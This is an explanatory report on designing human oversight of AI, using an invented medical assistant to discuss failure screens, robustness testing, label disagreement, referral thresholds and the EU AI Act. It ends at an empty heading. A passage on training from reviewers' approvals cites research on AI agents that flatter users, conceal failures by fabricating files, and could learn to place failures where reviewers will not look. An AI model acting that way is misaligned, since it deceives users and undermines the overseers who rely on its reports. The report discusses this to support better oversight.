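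A single set of assumptions about users also hides differences between them. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) divided the responses of 1,016 people in experiments on Microsoft's guidelines by thinking style, such as attitude to risk and whether a person learns by tinkering, and found 112 patterns that the overall averages had concealed. A reviewer who likes to tinker might discover an undo button on the first day, while one who prefers to learn a set procedure may need training to use it.

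### From principle to finished screen

Amershi and colleagues' guideline "Scope services when in doubt" advises that a system ask the user to clarify, or gracefully reduce its service, when it is uncertain about the user's goals. In the invented example of BetterTogether, the doctor's goal is clear but the system is uncertain about the patient, so the designer has to extend the guideline to cover that uncertainty.

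The laboratory's data feed goes down overnight. In the morning, DocBot uses a nine-day-old kidney test to plan treatment for a 71-year-old with an infection. The plan includes an antibiotic and a dose, and looks the same as every other plan.

The designer first decides what should trigger the narrower service. In this case, the missing kidney result affects the dose but not the choice of antibiotic. The designer can use a simple rule that DocBot proposes no dose if there is no kidney result from the last 24 hours. This rule doesn't require DocBot to detect its own uncertainty, which is a much harder problem.

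The designer should then remove the dose and leave the rest of the plan on the screen. Withholding the whole plan would waste the part that is sound, and showing the dose with a warning would tempt a busy doctor to accept it. Offering three doses would also be a bad idea, because without the test result the doctor has no basis for choosing one either. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, grouped the principles in 18 papers into eight kinds and noticed a conflict between those that call for accurate output and those that call for varied output that leaves the choice to the user. Offering a choice suits autocomplete, where the user knows which word they meant.

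The wording comes next. *Errors + Graceful Failure* recommends explaining why the system can't give a result and offering another way forward. Its example is an app that lacks the data to predict next year's flight prices and suggests checking again in a month. When a system hands a task back, the chapter adds, the person needs to know what the situation is, what to do next and how to do it. The finished screen contains:

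- a heading: "Antibiotic proposed. No dose proposed."
- the reason: "The latest kidney test is nine days old. The laboratory feed has been down since 02:10."
- an empty dose field, with the hospital's dosing table beside it
- three buttons: "Order kidney test", "Enter a newer result" and "Write my own plan"
- a note: "DocBot will propose a dose when a result from the last 24 hours is on file."

The "Approve" button doesn't work until the doctor has filled in the dose. The note at the bottom follows Herrmann's work on intervention. Normal service resumes by itself, and the doctor can see when it has.

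This screen prevents only one kind of error. If this morning's laboratory result is wrong, DocBot will still propose a dose with its usual confidence. The screen also depends on the doctor being able to calculate a dose without help, an ability the doctor may lose after a few years of accepting DocBot's doses.

### Fewer failures or less harm

Some features make the model fail less often, and others limit the harm when it fails. Of the eight principles in the table, only learning from corrections can make the model more accurate, and only if the developers use the corrections to improve it. *Feedback + Control* points out that a "show less of this" button may only filter what appears on the screen, without affecting the model. Undo, dismissal and temporary takeover reduce the harm from each error but do not change the error rate. Accuracy figures and update notices do not directly reduce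 the error rate or the harm, although they may help people decide when to be careful.

Narrowing the service is harder to classify, because the model is no better but the system gives fewer wrong answers. In an invented example, DocBot would get 900 out of 1,000 plans right, and a new rule makes it withhold 150, 60 of which would have been wrong. Of the 850 plans it still proposes, 810 are right and 40 are wrong, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95.3%. Whether patients benefit depends on how well the doctors handle the other 150.

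Reviewing the remaining plans also becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, because the break-even ratio for overrides rises from 9 to about 20. A hospital that narrows DocBot's service should therefore reconsider how its doctors use their time, since the withheld cases probably need them more.

An assessor should ask for different evidence for each type of feature. If a vendor says a feature makes the model more robust, the assessor can compare error rates on the same difficult inputs with and without it. For an override button, which limits the damage from failures, the assessor should test how often people press it in time and in the right cases. A vendor should not list the button as evidence of robustness, because it doesn't show how often the model fails.

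A feature that helps the user can make a system less robust. *Errors + Graceful Failure* gives the example of an email app that, whenever a user reports spam, explains why it failed to catch the message. The explanation might satisfy the user, but it would also help spammers get past the filter.

### The evidence behind the principles

Amershi and colleagues' test showed that designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them in many products. It wasn't designed to show whether following them makes people trust a product appropriately. The team excluded "build trust" as too vague and chose specific, observable guidelines that they thought were likely to contribute to it, which makes the list usable as a checklist. Even if "build trust" were precise, it would be a poor goal for a reviewer's screen, because reviewers should lose trust in a bad system.

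Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, tested the guidelines on ordinary users. Each participant read about two fictional office products, one that followed a guideline and one that violated it. The descriptions of how well the AI worked were identical. In the successful studies, which covered 16 guidelines and 1,043 participants, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline.

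In several of the studies, following the guideline also raised trust. In one study, only one of two products could explain the charts it recommended. Participants never saw an explanation, but its availability alone accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust ratings and 15% of the variation in ratings of the product's performance. Li and colleagues call this concerning, since people might trust a system because it offers explanations, regardless of their quality.

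Some of the extra trust was justified. Letting people edit the AI's slide layouts accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and a product is safer to depend on when people can fix its mistakes. Trust based on a feedback button is more doubtful. About a third of participants in that study preferred the product with the button because they expected it to learn from their feedback, but as Google's Guidebook warns, it may not.

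Some participants seemed to understand the danger. One person preferred an email app without a setting for marking contacts as important because they expected the app to fail and "would be watching it more closely and manually monitoring it". Another liked a program that bluntly told users they had made a mistake because it "sounds more confident, which makes me trust it more than I trust myself". These are single comments, but they show that a feature can make a person more or less watchful without changing how often the system is right.

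The guideline most relevant to appropriate trust tells designers to make clear how well the system performs. The study of this guideline compared a product that offered "designs you might like" with one that offered "designs you will like", and it failed. Of 60 participants, 22 couldn't tell the two products apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet one of the designers in the 2019 test had cited "we think you'll like" as a good example of this guideline. Users may not notice wording that an expert considers an honest warning. Microsoft's *How to better design AI* describes three more noticeable methods: stating the AI's accuracy outright, explaining how it works, and letting users control its performance.

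Li and colleagues' results are limited because participants only read about the products for a few minutes, which is very different from using them for months. The less reliable products "sometimes worked well" while the better ones did so "most of the time", and the researchers suspect this difference was too weak to convey the frustration of using a bad system. The study also measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anybody would have accepted more wrong answers.

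The evidence for the other sets is mixed. *Feedback + Control* cites published research but also draws on dozens of Google studies whose details are proprietary. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, propose that systems should interpret speech, gesture and gaze together, explain their interpretation as they act, and let people reject or change it. They say they have not built such a system or tested the idea on users.

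Zhu and colleagues cite experiments for most of their principles, but many used scripted agents that were far less capable than current ones. They reply that the principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, which outlasts any particular technology, and that more capable agents need them even more. This is plausible for broad principles such as letting people interrupt an agent, but less convincing for specific advice on how people react to errors, since an error in a scripted conversation may be much easier to spot than one in a thousand lines of code.

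Their principles also have different aims. One is to set accurate expectations, so that people trust an agent neither too much nor too little. Another is to repair trust after a failure by explaining the mistake and acknowledging it, because an experiment by Kox and colleagues found that explanations and expressions of regret worked best together. This could restore deserved trust if the developers have fixed the fault, but if they haven't, a well-designed apology will encourage people to rely on an agent that still has it.

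## Using people's knowledge to find and repair model weaknesses

A well-designed screen limits the harm from DocBot's mistakes, but DocBot will keep making them until its developers find the cause and repair the model. The developers do this before the first release and between later ones. The people who help them don't have to be reviewers, and might be doctors, support staff or crowdsourcing workers who label pictures for a dollar or two.

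Tocchetti and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found that several methods for making models robust already depended on people, but that researchers had paid little attention to how those people did the job. For example, people had to decide which altered sentences looked realistic, but hardly anyone had tested whether others agreed with them. Most of the research was about images, and it dealt with artificial attacks far more than ordinary flaws in the input.

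That gap has only partly closed. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, still covers the human role under discussion and future directions. Much of the newer work concerns realistic disturbances in medicine and disagreement among the people who label data.

### Deciding which disturbances are realistic

A developer tests robustness to natural disturbances by altering an input in a way that should make no difference and checking that the output stays about the same. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models that score hospital patients, requires the change in the score, |f(x′) − f(x)|, to stay below a small threshold.

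A program can alter thousands of records to test a model, but someone who knows the work has to judge which alterations could occur in practice and which leave the right answer unchanged. For example, deleting "no" from "no known allergies" leaves a fluent phrase but reverses its meaning.

Recent tests of medical AI build in this knowledge. *GAPS* (2025) rewrites clinical questions at three levels of difficulty without changing the clinical facts, using changes such as vague wording ("kidneys not great"), irrelevant detail and misleading premises. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) includes both general image flaws like blur and flaws specific to eight kinds of medical image, such as uneven staining on pathology slides.

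*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tests models that sort medical papers by type, such as clinical trial. It uses an expert-built medical vocabulary to swap the names of drugs, diseases and places, which rarely affect a paper's study type, and leaves the description of the method unchanged. Nobody has to approve each edit, because the vocabulary and the choice of categories that are safe to swap already reflect expert judgement.

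Experts asked to approve individual edits may not agree. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) had two board-certified clinicians judge 197 edits to medical test questions. One rated 54.8% of them semantically valid and the other 36.5%. Their kappa was only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They were much closer on whether an edit had changed the right answer. In 98.5% of cases, neither saw a clear change, although the stricter clinician called many of those ambiguous. It makes sense to ask about validity and answer changes separately, because an edit can leave the right answer unchanged and still produce a case no doctor would see.

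*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* plans a stricter check, in which two or three intensive-care physicians would review each type of alteration and the developers would revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement. With so few reviewers, 80% agreement means unanimity. If the two clinicians above had applied such a rule to their 197 edits, at most 36.5% would have passed as valid. Losing most of a test set is a serious drawback, but a test full of impossible patients may lead developers to repair weaknesses that don't matter.

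To learn whether the experts' time is well spent, a developer would have to make one model robust to disturbances chosen by experts and another robust to generic noise, then compare how often each fails in use. Low agreement between two clinicians is a reason to be cautious about the test, but it doesn't show whether the experts' time is well spent.

### Finding errors the model is confident about

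Researchers call errors that a model makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) describes a classifier that learns to tell dogs from cats by colour, because colour happens to separate them perfectly in its training photographs. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Active learning tends to miss errors the model makes with high confidence, because it shows people only examples on which the model's confidence is low. Referral, which passes doubtful cases to a person during use, has the same problem if it relies on the model's confidence. People therefore need other ways to find these errors, and between 2019 and 2021 researchers tried several tasks suited to people with no technical training.

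*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a program that summarises a model's confident predictions as simple rules and asks crowd workers to think of a case that breaks one. If the rule were "white animals are cats", for example, a worker would only have to think of a white dog. On three datasets, this approach found confident errors more efficiently than earlier methods.

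In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) had people look at a small set of confident errors and describe what the errors had in common. Classifiers then learned to recognise the pattern in new examples. This divides the work well, because a person can see from a few pictures that all the misread dogs are white but can't search a million photographs for more of them.

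*Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* adds a repair step to the search for errors. Crowd workers label the suspected errors, the developers retrain the model with those labels, and the search starts again.

### Comparing the model's features with an expert's

Even a model that answers correctly can have a weakness. For example, a model that recognises kitchens by their ceilings may pass every test and then fail when a kitchen's ceiling is changed. Developers can look for such weaknesses by comparing the features a model uses with those a person would expect it to use.

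In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a system for this and tested it on classifiers that name the type of room in a photograph. They recruited 300 people for each of two tasks.

In the first task, people specified what the model should know. Each worker saw a photograph and a list of objects that software had found in it. The worker struck out mistakes, rated each object's relevance and added anything missing, then picked the smallest set of objects that would identify the room. Correcting a list is easier than writing one, but these lists needed many corrections because the software scored only 33% at classifying objects.

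In the second task, people described what the model really used. A heat map showed which pixels had most influenced its answer, and workers drew boxes around the highlighted objects, named them and rated their relevance. Without these labels, a developer would have only a bright patch, which several objects might explain. Different people did the two tasks so that experience of one couldn't affect answers in the other.

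Comparing the results produces short diagnoses, for example that the model mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven. The system then looks for other confident predictions on similar images and flags them as likely errors.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are errors) and recall (the share of errors that are flagged). Across eight comparisons, their method scored on average 31% higher than the best earlier method. With 300 photographs annotated, adding the two human tasks improved precision by 26% and recall by 10%. Asking people what the model should know accounted for about 5% of each.

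The gain was uneven, and in one of the eight comparisons the new method found fewer of the errors than the earlier one (53% versus 63%). The researchers had also created many of the weaknesses, for instance by removing kitchens with ovens from the training photographs, and deliberate gaps like these may be neater than natural ones. But the system also found natural errors, including hospital rooms that the model misclassified as bathrooms because they had sinks.

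These results concern finding errors. That a model with human-like features will be more robust is still largely an assumption. Tocchetti and colleagues describe an early study in which Nourelahi and colleagues tested methods for handling unfamiliar inputs. They found no model that was consistently better both at handling such inputs and at using the features people expect. A model may perform well using features that no person would think of.

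The classifiers in that research are old. A language model's answers are harder to break down into objects, so the comparison may be less formal there. *ESCAPE* (2023) argued that developers lacked tools for inspecting systematic errors, and offered an interactive tool that links those errors to concepts people can name. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026), the experts were a software company's support staff.

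The company's first chatbot drew its answers from product manuals, which often differed from how the staff solved problems. The engineers rebuilt it around human-written procedures and gave the staff a web page where they could update topics, record questions the chatbot had failed to resolve and see which subjects it didn't cover. The study is qualitative, based on two engineers' diaries and eight interviews, so it shows how staff knowledge got into the system but not how much the answers improved.

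### Training on people's reasons

Developers can try to shape a model's features during training instead of inspecting them afterwards. The person who labels an example also gives a reason, perhaps by highlighting the words that decided it. The developers then penalise the model both for wrong answers and for relying on anything other than that reason. For example, if a doctor labels a note "urgent" and highlights "chest pain", a model that reaches the same label from the name of the ward is still penalised.

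Tocchetti and colleagues list several studies that trained models this way and call the direction promising, but they don't quantify the gain. They suggest borrowing methods from crowdsourcing research, such as wording tasks unambiguously and checking the quality of answers. This seems sensible, because annotators will interpret a vague instruction like "highlight the important words" differently.

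Reasons can also be wrong. Natarajan and colleagues point out that people who advise a model bring their own biases, and that a hostile adviser could mislead it, so the system has to estimate how credible each person is. A bad reason may do more damage than a bad label because it teaches the model to ignore useful evidence in many examples, rather than misleading it about one.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

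Developers often ask several people to label each example and keep only the majority's answer, which treats a narrow vote like a unanimous one. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied Instagram comments that five people had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments.

The alternative is to train on the votes themselves, known as soft labels. Suppose ten doctors read a patient's message, and six call it urgent while four do not. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss:

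loss = −Σ p log q

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the probability the model gives that label, and the sum runs over all labels. The table gives the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for two possible predictions.

| Model's prediction (urgent/not urgent) | Loss against the 60/40 vote | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 1.85 | 0.01 |
| 60/40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

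When the developers keep only the majority label, the model minimizes its loss by being nearly certain. Near-certainty leads to a high loss if they keep the full vote, because four doctors chose an answer to which the model gave a 1% chance. The loss is then lowest when the prediction matches the vote exactly. The remaining loss of 0.67 comes from the doctors' disagreement, and no model can remove it.

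*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 50 for each. Participants chose among ten categories, such as cat, deer and ship, which appeared in varying positions on the screen. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious picture, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got too many of these wrong.

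They trained eight types of image classifier on either the full votes or the single standard labels, and tested them on pictures that were less and less like the training set. On the most similar pictures, training on the full votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy loss by 29%. On the least similar, which included zebras that the models were supposed to call horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and loss fell by 38%. So the models trained on the full votes made only slightly fewer mistakes, but they were much less confident when wrong. They also resisted deliberate attacks better.

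Training on individual votes worked about as well as training on the percentages. A developer who has several labels for each example may therefore only need to keep the minority labels.

Later work has qualified these results. Collecting 50 new judgements of a picture also corrects its label if the old one was wrong, which alone could raise accuracy. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) relabelled images of digits and trained models on the old labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels to separate the effect of soft labels from that of corrected labels.

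Correcting the labels made little difference for ordinary handwritten digits. On images that people disputed, soft labels raised accuracy by about one to five percentage points, but they improved the models' probabilities more. With soft labels, the most capable of the three models gave probabilities for the disputed images that were less than half as far from the human votes as with majority labels (0.67 against 1.66 on a standard measure of divergence).

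Pavlovic and colleagues asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9, because people who are told to tick everything that applies tend to stop at the first plausible option, and because people are bad at stating their confidence as a number. About six annotators per image were enough, which makes the method far cheaper than the 2019 experiment suggested.

People also relabelled a set of ambiguous digits that a program had generated and another model had labelled. Their majority answer differed from the model's in about a third of cases. Developers who save money by having one model label data for another should probably have people check a sample first.

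Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found a similar pattern in tasks on politeness, logical inference and pictures. Soft labels reduced the divergence from people's votes by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and stayed about the same on the other two.

It is less clear how much of this requires training on disagreement. Label smoothing can also make a model less certain, by moving a small, fixed amount of probability from the chosen label to the others in every example. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier studies of soft labels, including the 2025 one, did not compare them with label smoothing.

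Bisharat and colleagues tested another low-effort method, calibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities. The standard form divides all the model's output scores by one number, chosen using examples set aside from training. On three datasets covering bullying, abuse and irony, calibration produced most of the improvement in matching people's votes, and retraining on soft labels added only a little. A developer with a working model should therefore try calibration first.

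Neither method can represent two groups that disagree. On the irony data, predicting the votes brought the model closer to both men's and women's judgements. But the gap between the groups remained, because the model gives only one set of probabilities for each comment.

Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the split in their votes is the correct target for a model. This is convincing for politeness, but less so for whether a scan shows a tumour, because that question has a correct answer. A calibrated system is right, for example, in 60% of the cases to which it gives 60% confidence. A model that has learned to copy a 60/40 split among doctors will be calibrated only if the majority is right about 60% of the time in such cases, which may not be true if the dissenters are the specialists. When the true answer becomes known later, from a biopsy for example, developers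 should check the model's confidence against it.

### Using reviewers' approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training a deployed system on its reviewers' approvals can make both the system and the review worse. Approvals provide a steady supply of labels without extra work, but a tired reviewer might approve a plan because it reads well when an alert one would have questioned it. If developers count such approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then look less closely, and their next approvals will be even weaker evidence that a plan is good.

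An invented example shows how this could happen unintentionally. Alert doctors approve 90% of DocBot's right plans and 40% of its wrong ones, while tired doctors approve 88% and 80%. A smoothly written summary raises each rate by ten percentage points. Alert doctors therefore approve a wrong plan with a smooth summary 50% of the time, far less often than the 90% for a right plan with a plain summary. Tired doctors approve the smooth wrong plan 90% of the time and the plain right plan 88% of the time. A model trained on the tired doctors' approvals would learn to favor smooth writing over correctness.

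Flattery can distort approvals in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust overly agreeable models. They also cite a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which people gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Other studies they cite found that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict where its reviewer wouldn't look might learn to put its failures there.

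Researchers have observed the parts of this loop separately, but the full loop, in which tired reviewers' approvals train a system that tires them further, has been argued for and not measured. It is plausible enough to act on because the precaution takes little effort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. A hospital that already plants known errors in its doctors' work has such a measure, and could exclude from the training data any approvals from periods when the doctors missed most of the planted errors.

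## Deciding which cases a person should review

Some of DocBot's plans will still be wrong, however well its developers repair it. The doctors at BetterTogether review every plan, which takes time and gives them many chances to wrongly change a correct one. The hospital could instead let DocBot's safest plans go ahead without review and send the doctors the rest. It would then have to decide what the doctors should do with those cases and how to choose them.

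### The reviewer's job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight may also reassure the public, but by this definition it is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

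"Deliberate" means that the organisation gives the job to particular people and trains them for it. Even then, overseers may leave the work to each other. Gaube and colleagues saw this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

They describe three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
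- Error detection: the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, until the two together outperform either alone.

If DocBot refers a patient to a doctor without proposing a plan, the doctor must be able to plan the treatment unaided. If DocBot includes a plan, the doctor has to check it for errors. No doctor sees the plans for patients DocBot doesn't refer, so somebody has to monitor those plans in another way.

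Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report about one patient. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers study results from many patients and retrain the system or restrict its use. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts, for example by using patients' reports to demand retraining. The fewer cases a hospital refers for human review, the more it depends on the systemic layer to find errors.

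A reviewer also needs to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an option that is practical at that moment. Referral mostly helps with noticing. Knowing that a case is doubtful does little to help a doctor who has no current kidney result and no time to order one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

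- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This list does not require a person to check every output, and under the Article, oversight should be in proportion to the risk. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

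Letting some cases through without review may conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions based on personal data, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. Having a person sign off doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court asked whether the automated score had been decisive, even if a person could have decided otherwise.

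Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names one. They doubt the provision will achieve much as written. It places the duty on providers, but the organisations that use the systems control many of the causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Article 26(2) requires those organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes making overseers aware of automation bias.

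Enforcement will also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval doesn't prove bias, because a careful reviewer might have made the same mistake. Experts might have to infer bias from working conditions, or from time stamps that show how quickly the reviewer approved each case. Sometimes people will disagree about the right answer. Suppose an AI system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to a job interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair.

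A provider could comply with the Act by displaying a warning that nobody reads. It could also comply by encouraging reviewers to doubt everything, which would probably do more harm than good if the system is very accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the biases that the Act leaves out.

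Those standards are mostly unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

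### How a system refers a case

Since at least 1970, researchers have studied models that can decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and uses the term "rejector" for the component that decides when to decline.

A rejector may need to send a case to a person because the case is ambiguous or novel. A case is ambiguous when the available information doesn't determine the answer. For example, two patients with identical records may need different drugs because the deciding fact isn't in the record, and training on more records of the same kind won't help. A case is novel when it is unlike the training data. Examples include a child in a system built for adults, a reading from a broken sensor and an input altered by an attacker.

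Developers can put the rejector in three places:

- Before the model, it screens each input and passes on only those that resemble the training data. Developers can add it to any existing model, and it is easy to see why it referred a case. But it has no access to the model's answer, so it is poorly suited to ambiguous cases.
- After the model, it refers cases in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. This works for ambiguous cases, but only as well as the confidence score does.
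- Trained into the model, it makes "refer" one of the possible outputs. The model can then concentrate on the cases it will keep. Developers have to design such a model specially, and may have to retrain it to change how many cases it refers.

A model's coverage is the share of cases it decides by itself. Raising the confidence threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage. A model that answers only the easiest cases can look excellent, so a buyer should ask for accuracy at several levels of coverage.

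A system can handle a declined case without sending it to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers systems that fall back on a default ranking or hold back an automated action. If the case does go to a person, it matters whether that person will do better than the model. Learning to defer takes this into account, unlike a plain rejector. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained a model and its referral rule together. In another version, a second model estimates how likely the person is to be wrong, and the system compares this estimate with its own confidence.

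The system can also learn which reviewer to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test on picture judgements that Peterson and colleagues collected in 2019. The researchers grouped the judgements into three "experts" and added errors until each was right only about 44% of the time. Their method was more accurate, and had a lower combined penalty for errors and consultations, than a system that sent every picture with less than 50% confidence to an expert chosen at random. Random choice is easy to beat, though, so a hospital would want to know whether the method also beats a simple rule, such as sending kidney patients to the kidney specialist.

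Letting either the person or the model decide alone can waste information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the model has one feature of a case and the expert has another. Each is right half the time, so any rule for choosing between them is also right half the time, but a model that uses both features does better. In an invented medical version, a patient needs the high dose if they have exactly one of two conditions. Each condition affects half of all patients, independently of the other. DocBot has information about one condition and the doctor has information about the other, so either alone can only guess, but the two facts together determine the right dose. DocBot should therefore ask this doctor for the missing fact instead of handing over the decision.

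### When a review is worth its cost

A hospital can set the confidence threshold by comparing the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, C the cost of an error, R the cost of a review and h the probability that the reviewer's final answer is wrong. If the AI decides, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If a person reviews the case, it is R + hC. The hospital should refer the case when:

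(1 − p)C > R + hC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives:

p < 1 − h − R/C

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 4 in the same units, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The hospital should refer cases in which the AI's confidence is below 1 − 0.10 − 4/100, or 86%. At 80% confidence, the expected loss is 20 if the AI decides and 14 if a person reviews the case (4 for the review plus 10 for the reviewer's possible errors). At 90%, the AI's expected loss falls to 10, so a review isn't worthwhile.

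The table shows how the threshold changes with other invented figures.

| Cost of an error | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Refer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 3% | 93% |
| 100 | 4 | 40% | 56% |

Higher stakes justify referring more cases to a person, but the reviewer's own error rate sets a limit. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the confidence threshold below which the AI refers a case never reaches 90%, however serious an error would be, because above that level the AI is more reliable than the reviewer. When errors are very serious, a more accurate reviewer changes the threshold more than a cheaper one does.

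The reviewer's error rate must be measured on cases like those the system refers. These tend to be harder than average, so a doctor who is wrong on 10% of all patients may be wrong on far more of the referred ones. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, so a hospital could calculate separate thresholds for, say, antibiotics and chemotherapy.

Doctors often don't have time to review every plan that qualifies. If 300 plans qualify and the doctors can review only 100, the hospital should choose the 100 with the largest expected saving, (1 − p − h)C − R. These aren't always the plans the AI is least sure about. With the same costs of 100 and 4, reviewing a plan has an expected saving of 16 if the AI has a 75% chance of being right and the doctor has a 95% chance, but an expected loss of 4 if each has a 50% chance.

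### When the confidence score is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, which may stop being true after a distribution shift. Suppose DocBot, which was trained on adults' records, assigns 95% confidence to its plans for children but gets only 80% of them right.

Since 95% is above the threshold of 86%, DocBot refers none of these plans for review. By its own figures, the expected cost of not reviewing a plan is 5, but the real figure is 20, and a review would cost 14. Over 1,000 children, the hospital bears a cost of 20,000 instead of 14,000. Raising the threshold above 95% would catch these plans, but the hospital would also have to review many adults' plans that are not worth reviewing.

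A detector of unfamiliar inputs can help because it doesn't use the model's confidence. Some detectors draw a boundary around the training data, and others estimate how likely each new input was to appear in that data. Either type should easily flag a six-year-old patient. The hospital could then refer every child, whatever DocBot's confidence.

It can be hard to decide how unusual an input must be before a person reviews it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a detector has to give strange inputs a higher score than anything in the training data. Otherwise, a high threshold will send nothing for review and a low one will send ordinary cases. Developers can add artificial examples of strange inputs to the training data, but these may not resemble the real ones. A detector will also miss a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If local bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic,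 this month's patients may have the same symptoms and test results as last month's, but DocBot's usual treatment plan will no longer work.

Random audits can catch that kind of change. The hospital picks some of the unreferred plans at random, regardless of DocBot's confidence, and has a doctor review them. If 95% of the plans are correct, an audit of 50 should find two or three errors. If 80% are correct, it should find about ten. Fewer than one in 5,000 audits would find ten or more errors by chance if the 95% figure were true.

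Those numbers assume that the auditor is always right. If the auditor is wrong 10% of the time in a task with two possible answers, they will disagree with DocBot on about seven of the 50 plans if DocBot is 95% accurate and about 13 if it is 80% accurate. That difference is much easier to mistake for chance. A second doctor should therefore settle the disagreements, or the hospital should wait to see how the patients respond.

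Audits matter even more if the system adjusts its own referral rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system that uses answers from busy experts to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of stated confidence. The feedback arrives late and covers only the cases the system refers. If the system never refers plans with a stated confidence of 95%, it will get no feedback from reviewers on whether that confidence is justified.

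### Tests of referral with real people

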